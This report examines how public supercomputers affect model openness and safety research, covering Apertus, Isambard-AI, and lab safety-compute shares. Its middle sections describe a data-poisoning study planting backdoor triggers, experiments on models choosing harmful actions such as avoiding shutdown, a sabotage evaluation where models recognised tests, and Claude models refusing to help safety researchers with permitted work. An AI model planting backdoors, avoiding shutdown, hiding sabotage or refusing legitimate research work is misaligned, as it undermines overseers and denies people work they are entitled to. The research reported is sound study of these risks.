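Public compute might change how much researchers share, even if it seldom changes what they study. Some of the most open language models were trained on public supercomputers. But a British start-up is using Isambard-AI for a model it plans to sell, and several Chinese companies give away the weights of models far stronger than any a university has trained. To test whether public money makes models more open, researchers would need to separate its effect from the habits of the people who receive it.

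### Degrees of openness

People call a model "open" when its developers have published anything from the weights alone to the whole record of how they made it. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, treat openness as a matter of degree and want bodies that certify "digital public goods" to adopt the Model Openness Framework, which grades a model by the parts its developers release. No AI system had yet been certified as a digital public good when they wrote.

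| What the developers publish | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| A paper | Learn what the developers chose to report |
| Weights | Run the model in private, examine its internals and train it further |
| Code | Check the training method and rerun the tests |
| Training data, or scripts that rebuild it | Look up what the model had read |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Find out when a behaviour first appeared |
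| A permissive licence | Legally use, change and share all of the above |

Most "open" models have open weights and little else. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) note in *Apertus* that developers of such models often reveal almost nothing about the training data beyond its token count. One likely reason is legal risk. If a company trained on copyrighted books without permission, publishing a list of its training data would give the books' authors evidence for a lawsuit.

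### Models trained on public machines

BLOOM is the best-known early example of a publicly funded model. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The model has 176 billion parameters, and its main training run took about a million A100 GPU-hours. BigScience published the weights, the code, intermediate checkpoints and much of the training data. The licence forbids certain harmful uses, so BLOOM is less open than a model with no restrictions on use.

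Apertus, from September 2025, took much more computing power to train. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the national supercomputing centre and trained it on the centre's Alps machine, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74×10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, or an eighth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The GPU-hours figure excludes failed runs and time lost to slow hardware.

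The Apertus team released the weights, the code, intermediate checkpoints, the tests and the scripts that prepare the training data, all under permissive licences. The team could be open about its data because it had left out websites whose owners objected to AI companies collecting their text. If an owner had opted out by January 2025, the team also removed that site's pages from copies of the web made years earlier.

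The team was equally open about what went wrong. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a fault in Nvidia's driver software that slowed training unpredictably, file storage that couldn't keep up, and a bug in the Linux operating system that crashed machines. It also points readers to the public training recipes and credits engineers from Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer, with helping to solve the problems. Other public computing centres with similar machines can use this information even if they don't use the model.

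OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2 trained one version of the first OLMo model on LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, and another on a commercial cluster. It published the data, code, weights and checkpoints in early 2024. American public support came later, in August 2025, when NSF pledged $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, to an Ai2 project to build open models for scientists. Ai2 had already chosen to be open, so the NSF money can't have caused that choice, though it may help Ai2 keep releasing its models openly.

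The table adds three models from other European groups. The Apertus figure is the team's own estimate, and the rest are rough calculations that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Public machine | Year | Training operations | Released besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | Jean Zay, France | 2022 | 4×10^23 | Code, checkpoints and much of the data |
| OLMo 7B (one version) | LUMI, Finland | 2024 | 1×10^23 | Code, data and checkpoints |
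| Poro 34B | LUMI, Finland | 2024 | 2×10^23 | Checkpoints |
| Minerva 7B | Leonardo, Italy | 2024 | 1×10^23 | Details of the public datasets it used |
| EuroLLM 9B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2024 | 2×10^23 | A paper on the data and method |
| Apertus 70B | Alps, Switzerland | 2025 | 6.7×10^24 | Code, data scripts, checkpoints and tests |

All six models have open weights, but they aren't a fair sample of models trained on public computers. A company that trains a model on one and keeps it private may never say where the model was trained.

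### What has come out of Isambard-AI

Britain does not yet have an equivalent of Apertus. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have released a large open-weight model trained from scratch on Isambard-AI. The models developed on the machine so far mostly adapt or build on other people's work.

One is Whittle 9B, which the Newcastle company Literal Labs unveiled on 1 December. According to Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026), the company started from an open Alibaba model and restricted every weight to one of three values, which cut the model's memory requirement from 18.4 gigabytes to 2. It is unclear whether outsiders can download Whittle 9B.

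Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) describes a model that reasons in both English and Welsh. Bangor, University College London and Nvidia developed it on Isambard-AI using Nvidia's open datasets and techniques. The project had already produced a small model, Caernarfon 3B. *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes Caernarfon 3B as the first language model trained solely on British compute.

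The start-up Cosine is using compute from the government's Sovereign AI programme to build Lumen Sovereign, a model for organisations that handle sensitive code and data. The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that large British companies have joined a coalition behind it. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* describes plans for a trillion-parameter version and a commercial launch in early 2027. Customers will be able to run the model on their own GPUs without an internet connection, so some of them may hold a copy of the weights. That would give a bank control over its data but would not let independent researchers check the model for flaws.

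The government gives some compute specifically to open projects. In June 2026 it announced a fund of just over £500,000 in compute for the best open-source projects from a hackathon, according to *New backing for open source AI builders*. At an illustrative £2 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 250,000 hours for all the winners together, while a single start-up backed by the Sovereign AI fund can get a million hours.

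Private British firms have also released or promised open models. Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B* (2026) announces an open-weight model and acknowledges building on work by the OLMo team and others. Civo's *The UK's first sovereign LLMs are here* promises a large open-source model called Jupiter.

### Is public money the cause?

Sorting models by who made them, as well as by whose computer they used, suggests that the developer matters more.

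| | Public machine | Private machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Universities and non-profit bodies** | Apertus: weights, code, data scripts and checkpoints | Later OLMo models: weights, code, data and checkpoints |
| **Companies** | Lumen Sovereign: a commercial product | Kimi K3: open weights; Anthropic's Claude: closed |

Universities reward people for publishing, and Ai2 exists to do open research, so both would probably share their models whoever paid for the chips. Companies share when it suits their business. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how American firms such as Meta pioneered the release of open weights and Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. Free weights can attract developers who might otherwise build on a rival's model, and Alibaba can rent those developers the cloud computers to run its models. Chinese firms may also get public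 subsidies, but the Shanghai and Beijing voucher schemes list no requirement to release a model.

These companies release strong models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. But the companies usually release only the weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name only a few organisations that have released more, among them BigScience and Ai2.

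Early public help did not commit the French company Mistral to openness later, when its interests changed. The company thanked the operators of the public supercomputer Leonardo for their help when it released its first model in 2023. It published that model's weights but not its training data. Five months later it was selling access to a stronger model, Mistral Large, without releasing its weights. It still releases some models, including Clipstral, a small model for searching images and video.

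Public compute seems to affect how large a fully open model can be. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the main Apertus run would have cost about $12 million, which few university groups could pay. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the result as the first fully open model on that scale. Without Alps, the team would probably still have published everything, but its model would have been much smaller and much less useful.

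### When universities lost federal money

The best evidence that the source of funding can change openness comes from outside AI. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied how American academics were affected when federal money for their narrow field suddenly fell by at least 40%. They used grant payments, tax records, patents and publications to follow about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, and compared those in the affected fields with those whose fields had no such cut.

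Researchers in the affected fields replaced part of the lost money with private funding, but their total funding still fell by 14%. In fields that normally attract some private money, private funding rose by 29%, although that estimate is borderline significant.

| Outcome after a large federal cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being named as an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
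| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down about 80% |

The extra patents were of lower quality on average, and private companies were more likely to own them. More than 40% of the company-owned patents belonged to the firm that funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if ownership were random. Babina and colleagues attribute this to contracts. Companies that sponsor university research usually ask for broad rights over the results, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise them.

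The percentages make the rise in patenting look more important than it was. In an average year, about two in every 1,000 people in the study were named on a patent, but those 1,000 people published about 300 papers. Doubling the number of inventors and cutting the number of papers by 15% therefore means two or three more inventors and about 45 fewer papers a year for every 1,000 people.

The design deals well with the worry that funding fell because a field had run out of ideas. The cuts were temporary, and the economists found no change in overall patenting in the same areas of technology. The result for publications is less secure, because it is no longer statistically significant after allowing for people in the same department or field being affected together. The fall in highly cited papers, basic research and papers in leading journals remains significant after the same adjustment.

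The study is at most suggestive for AI, because it counts publications in PubMed, a database of medicine and the life sciences, and doesn't cover model weights or code. The cuts also affected research grants, not computing time. If a company pays a doctoral student's salary and the state provides the GPUs, the company's contract may determine what the student can publish, unless the compute programme has its own rule, as NAIRR does.

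### What openness adds to safety research

Open weights are enough for a lot of safety work. For example, Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* describes how researchers found patterns of activity inside an open-source model that accompanied unwanted behaviour, then adjusted its weights to weaken those patterns while keeping its useful abilities. They needed access to the weights, which a company's chat window doesn't provide, but they didn't need to know what data the model was trained on.

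Other questions can't be answered without the training data. If a model recites a page of a book word for word, that could be a rare accident, or the model could be prone to leaking private text. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how many times the page appeared in the data.

The Apertus team tested whether its model would memorise text from its training data. The team planted passages from old books in the data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. It trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which skips some of the tokens in each passage when correcting the model's predictions, so the model is never trained to predict the full text. The team then gave the model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. The model mostly could not, even after 128 exposures. The team also documented cases where the method failed.

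Outsiders can repeat this test because the planted passages are public. The team also published a second set of planted material for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips text into the training data to make a model misbehave. Researchers can use the intermediate checkpoints to look for when during training such text takes effect, which would be impossible if only the final weights had been released.

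A fully open model is less useful for safety research if it is much weaker than the models people use. In Flower Labs' own tests, Lizzy 7B scored 77.9% on a set of mathematics problems and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 22.4%, though Apertus did better on a multiple-choice quiz about Britain. Memorisation probably works much the same way in both, but a model that can barely solve a multi-step problem is poorly suited to studying how models plan to deceive.

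### The case against releasing weights

A developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, and no government could switch off a model already on thousands of private computers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case where closed models were switched off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

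Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The method the Imperial researchers used to weaken unwanted behaviour could also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some open models may have few effective safeguards to begin with. When British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It fully breached a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten, but the testers had switched off their safeguards to measure what they could do.

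Defenders of open release reply that a new model adds danger only if it helps people do something they couldn't do with existing models. This is a good defence of Apertus, because anyone looking for help with a cyberattack would choose Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters. Withholding Apertus would have protected hardly anyone and would have denied researchers access to its data and checkpoints. The June 2026 shutdown also supports the case for open release, because safety teams that relied on either of Anthropic's models lost access along with everyone else, and a shutdown like that can't interrupt experiments on downloaded weights.

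The reply would be much weaker if a publicly funded model were better than existing open models at something dangerous. Such a model could be a small one trained on biological data or a very large general one trained on a machine like JUPITER.

In such a case the developers could publish the code and most of the data, and let selected researchers study the weights and checkpoints on the public machine. Weights are the riskiest part to release because anyone with suitable hardware can use them at once. Someone with only the code and data for a model like Apertus would still need about 6 million GPU-hours to recreate it, which would stop most criminals but not a hostile state. The developers would also have to be careful with the data because, if they had filtered out texts about dangerous pathogens, for example, an attacker could learn exactly what to read from a public list of those texts.

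## Safety research done with public compute

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed material related to biological threats from training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they largely resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

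Public compute supported only part of this work. The team used Britain's Isambard cluster for the tampering tests, in which they tried to restore the missing knowledge. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs for developing the filters, and the team thanks another company, Prime Intellect, for help with hardware problems during the main training runs. The most expensive stage therefore seems to have run on private machines. The British government would be overclaiming if it credited the whole study to public compute.

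### Experiments that credit British machines

Geodesic Research, a safety group in Cambridge, tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes the model behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. For two of them, the team added synthetic texts, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly. It then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as avoiding shutdown.

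| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices on questions that matched the synthetic texts | Harmful choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test because the team wrote no synthetic texts for those questions. Good examples still helped a great deal there, but bad ones made no difference. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that bad role models produced misaligned behaviour, which overstates the result.

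The benefit of good examples lasted through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But it scored up to four percentage points lower on general tests of ability. Two-option questions are also a crude measure, and models this small can't carry out the kinds of sabotage that worry safety researchers most.

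Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, more than three times the earlier estimate for a model of this size. At that rate, the ten-model pathogen experiment would need about 200,000 GPU-hours instead of 61,000. Tice and colleagues saved most of one run by reusing a model from *Deep Ignorance*. They credit two private supporters and the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, and write that the research wouldn't have been possible without this support. They don't say how much computing each provided.

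According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic texts in its own experiments.

A follow-up from the same group, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), was less successful. Training data can teach a model a useful skill and a harmful habit at the same time, and the group wanted the model to learn only the skill. They invented a new token and taught a 120-billion-parameter open model that bad behaviour belonged only in contexts marked with it. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice in those contexts. When they tested it without the token, it still gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not first been taught what the token meant.

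But a simpler method, openly asking for bad behaviour during training, worked better, and the result did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Publishing these limits can save other safety teams months of work on the same idea. According to the acknowledgements, the work was possible only because the AI Security Institute gave the team access to Isambard. This is direct evidence of additionality, but it comes from the people who received the compute.

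### Who trained the poisoned models?

Another study asked how many documents an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models because they read so much. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. Most of the team worked at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for AI research. The main experiment had four steps:

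1. The team wrote documents that contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.
2. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 of them through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.
3. It trained 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of planted documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models.
4. It checked whether each model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

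A hundred documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size tested. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release.

Training the 72 models would take about 175,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, nearly three-quarters of it for the nine largest. The paper credits two public machines, Isambard-AI and the University of Birmingham's Baskerville cluster. It links Baskerville to smaller follow-up experiments but doesn't name the computer that trained the 72 models. Javier Rando, who was affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the training experiments with advice from Anthropic colleagues, so Anthropic may have supplied much of the computing. The University of Bristol lists the study among Isambard-AI's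 achievements, but nobody outside the team can tell how much of it the public paid for.

Isambard-AI also supports borderline safety research. *MoRFI* (2026), which credits the machine, looks for features inside three language models that help explain their behaviour. Its ethics statement presents interpretability as a way to make such models safer to use, so a funder that classified projects by stated purpose could reasonably count it as safety research.

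### Testing other people's models

Access to companies' models can matter more than chips when the UK AI Security Institute tests them. The institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In its 2026 results, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The Mythos version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. The institute had already tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a single round of access may not be enough to judge a model that its developer keeps improving.

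In April 2026 the institute published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 would secretly sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model acted as the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions, and Petri, an open-source testing tool, coordinated the two. The team varied the aim of the research, the kind of work, whether the work would change the tested model itself, and whether a user was present.

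An automated grader flagged a small number of cases as sabotage, but people checked a sample of them and found only false alarms. The team therefore found no sabotage, but warns that a model might hold off on sabotage until it was confident of not being caught.

The models also sometimes raised the possibility that they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early version of Opus 4.5 in 17%. The institute had built more realistic scenarios to reduce this problem, and on ordinary coding tasks the models could hardly tell them from real use. They still recognised many of the sabotage scenarios as tests, partly because the situations were unusually sensitive.

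The study's credibility depends on its method and on what the companies let the testers see. The website AI Tech Connect links the study to Isambard-AI and argues that it is credible because it ran on a national supercomputer. But the paper does not name any computer, and all four models were closed, so they almost certainly ran on servers that their developers owned or rented.

### The Alignment Project

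The institute also pays outside researchers. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and new partners later brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities, UKRI and government bodies from Canada and Australia.

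More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied, and the institute shortlisted 101. A research sponsor helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal over four weeks, and a separate panel then assessed the revised proposals. Sixty teams, about one in thirteen applicants, won awards averaging about £450,000. The money can pay for salaries as well as computing.

The project's computing comes from Amazon, with up to £5 million in cloud credits listed in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At an illustrative £2 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy 2.5 million hours, enough for about 40 experiments at the original 61,000-hour estimate or 12 at the higher one. The project's published terms don't mention time on Isambard-AI, so its results shouldn't be credited to that machine unless a team reports using it.

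Some winners hardly need GPUs. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford plan to test a training method with more predictable results, and they will need enough compute to try it on models of a useful size.

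These are plans, and it will take time to see what the grants achieve. The roughly 41 shortlisted teams that did not get grants would make a good but small comparison group. The UK AI Security Institute originally promised another round for the summer, but in *The Alignment Project* it now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants instead.

### Looking inside large models from a laptop

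In the United States, Northeastern University leads the National Deep Inference Fabric with $9 million from NSF. The project addresses a common hardware problem in interpretability research by keeping large open-weight models running on shared servers. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of a model's internal signals to record or change, and sends it over the internet. The server runs the program inside the model and returns the results.

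Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models with open weights, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so running it takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and an academic with four GPUs can't load it at that precision. If many researchers share one running copy, none of them needs eleven chips of their own, and the chips don't sit idle while one person reads the results. But sharing a copy doesn't give researchers access to the internals of closed models, or show how different training data would have changed an open one.

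NAIRR supports the Fabric and some other safety projects, but its published abstracts describe only each team's plans. To learn what a team found, an evaluator has to find the team's papers and check which computer the team credits in them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models for the federal government as part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre is separate from NAIRR, so this publicly funded safety research isn't evidence of what NAIRR achieves.

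### Europe and China

The European Union also separates testing from supercomputing. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help. The contracts pay for expertise and tests covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for time on EuroHPC's machines.

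EuroHPC machines have contributed to safety research indirectly by training open models that others can study, such as the version of OLMo trained on LUMI. The Apertus team's memorisation test is a more direct European example, but it ran on Alps, a Swiss machine outside the AI factory network.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's OpenCompass system, which runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory also studies interpretability and the safety of robots. In Beijing, a group led by Zeng Yi has developed tests for risks, including catastrophic ones, and Tsinghua University works on international standards for evaluation.

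Graylin and colleagues don't name the computers behind this work, so it can't be credited to China's national computing network or its vouchers. Several people they spoke to in China argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because companies short of computing power do less testing. This is plausible, but it also suits companies that want more chips. Graylin and colleagues also describe Chinese frontier labs as treating safety mainly as obeying government rules, so the labs might use extra chips to train larger models rather than to do more testing.

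### What holds outside researchers back

Even teams with public compute have had to limit what they trained. Tice and colleagues didn't have enough compute to repeat their training runs with different random starting points, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences between their models. They also chose to train several small models instead of fewer, more capable ones that might show advanced forms of deception. Souly, Rando and colleagues ran some of their follow-up experiments on existing checkpoints because training from scratch took so much compute. The University of Bristol reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI, a public machine, has been oversubscribed.

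Training also takes engineering skill. Tice and colleagues thank open-source developers whose software saved them from building their own system for training across many chips. Building one would have left them less time for the safety question.

More chips and engineers still wouldn't give an outsider access to a closed model.

| Research question | What researchers can do with open models | When they need a lab's help |
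|---|---|---|
| Which internal signals accompany a false answer? | Examine any model they can download and run | To examine a closed model |
| How does training data change behaviour? | Train small models on different data | To find out whether the same happens in a frontier model |
| Will a model assist with an attack? | Test open models with or without safeguards | To test a closed model before release or without safeguards |
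| Does a model's reasoning reveal a plan to deceive? | Read everything the model writes | To read reasoning that the company hides |

The sabotage study shows how partial access can distort a comparison. The institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. The testers found no mention in GPT-5's output that it might be in a test, but they saw much less of what it wrote, so its score of zero doesn't show that it was less suspicious than the other models.

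Safety researchers may also find that their AI assistants refuse to help. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help the institute's staff format descriptions of the sabotage scenarios. On another project it agreed to help only after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. The team describes such refusals as rare, but they could become a bigger problem as researchers hand more of their work to AI.

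It isn't clear which of these limits affects the most people. The 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues measured access to chips among academic AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. Chips and engineers are probably the main constraint on studies of how training shapes behaviour, while access to the models is the main constraint on evaluating the most capable ones before their public release.

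### How independent are public testers?

A government institute doesn't sell AI models, so it can publish unwelcome findings without threatening its income. The AI Security Institute publicly reported refusals by Anthropic's models, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) is about a security incident in the institute's own tests. But for its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and outsiders don't know what it has decided to keep private.

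The institute also relies on companies for access to the models it tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that there is no duty to report when a company refuses access. If a model is missing from the institute's published results, a reader can't tell whether the company refused, the institute never asked, or the results are secret.

Companies also have some influence over the UK AI Security Institute's grants. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also funders. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A team that planned to expose flaws in a funder's models would have reason to worry, although this doesn't show that any company blocked a project. In May 2026 the institute also announced a partnership with Microsoft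 to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

The institute's guaranteed share of AIRR partly protects it from companies, because it can keep studying open models if a company withdraws access to its own. The share does not protect it from ministers, who created the institute and, by Rost's count, have changed its remit twice. A future minister could direct it away from alignment without reducing its compute.

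The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more obvious conflict of interest, since it builds models that compete with those it might test. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can require companies to hand over models before release.

The European Commission has the strongest legal position, because the AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation and fine companies that refuse. But it also wants European AI companies to succeed, and it may eventually have to evaluate models trained in gigafactories it helped fund.

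## How private labs' safety compute compares

Frontier labs also do safety research, on much larger computers than outsiders can apply to use. If one lab already uses more compute for safety than a whole national machine could supply, the case for public compute can't rest on quantity alone. Checking this requires knowing how much computing power a lab has, what share goes to research, and how much of that research is about safety. Among the largest labs, only Anthropic appears to have published the safety share.

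### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic says it measures compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

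The 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for one week's work, according to Gan. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. If a new training method made a model both more honest and better at following instructions, Anthropic would count none of the GPU-hours as safety research, while a funder that classified work by its main purpose might count all of them.

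Anthropic also argues that measuring its safety effort by share of compute understates it, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is reasonable, since some safety projects need only a GPU or two. But it also means outsiders can't judge the effort without knowing how many people work on safety, which the 6% figure doesn't measure.

Safety's share of compute in a single week can also be misleading. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute a week, six of them for safety, and then starts a training run that takes another 50. Safety's share falls to 4%, although the safety teams have as much compute as before.

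News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as safety's share within AI-driven research. Only the second reading concerns safety, so it is better not to use the 12% in a comparison.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Comparing that 20% with Anthropic's 6% overstates OpenAI's commitment, because the pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, and its compute has grown greatly since.

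Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, which would have been little more than 1% of the roughly 1.74 million OpenAI had by the end of 2025. The base may have been larger, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The wording is also unclear about whether the safety team would get a fifth of the chips throughout the four years or a fixed number of GPU-hours to use gradually.

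The team meant to receive the compute lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team its 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. The four-year commitment runs until July 2027, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has delivered.

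### Google DeepMind, and counting papers instead

No public figure exists for the share of Google DeepMind's compute that goes to safety, and even its total compute is uncertain. Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, but about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total.

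| Lab | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Research share of compute spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (likely range 1.25–2.19 million) | About 75% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 | 20% of 2023 compute pledged; no published result |
| Anthropic | 1.1–1.3 million | About 60% in 2025 | About 6% of research compute in one week of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under 2 million | No public figure | No public figure |

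Without compute figures, one can try counting publications. An informal count used the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and a statistical model then fitted a trend for each lab. Safety's share of publications fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The differences between the labs were barely larger than the margin of error.

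The method has serious weaknesses. The count missed the many safety results that Anthropic publishes on a separate website. DeepMind's list includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. A paper on a list is also not equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

Even a perfect count of publications would be a poor guide to how much of a lab's research is on safety, because labs rarely publish research that would help a rival build a stronger model. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes a paper on every safety project but on only 10 of the capability projects, safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its projects.

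### What an auditor would need

Gan points out that labs do not yet keep the records an audit of safety compute would need. In its registration statement, the filing a company makes before offering shares to the public, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual ...". An auditor could check how many chips Anthropic rents, but would have to reconstruct what each one was used for.

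Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal safety teams and independent auditors, but the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

Dean and Larsen propose a system of records that would make an audit possible:

1. For each research job, the lab logs the GPU-hours, type of chip, time, person responsible, code and data. It also records any other jobs that this one started.
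2. It converts different chips to a common unit, and uses AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from everything else. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work. Projects that use more compute are more likely to appear.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

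In a hypothetical disclosure, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. Other research is therefore about 6% of the lab's research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic's classifiers also used 4% of its compute, counting them as safety would roughly double its safety compute.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to publish such reports regularly, as a first step towards slowing AI development. To enforce a slowdown, auditors would need to catch capability research disguised as something else. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, because misclassifying them would hardly affect the pace of progress. But anyone measuring safety research would miss much of it by ignoring those activities.

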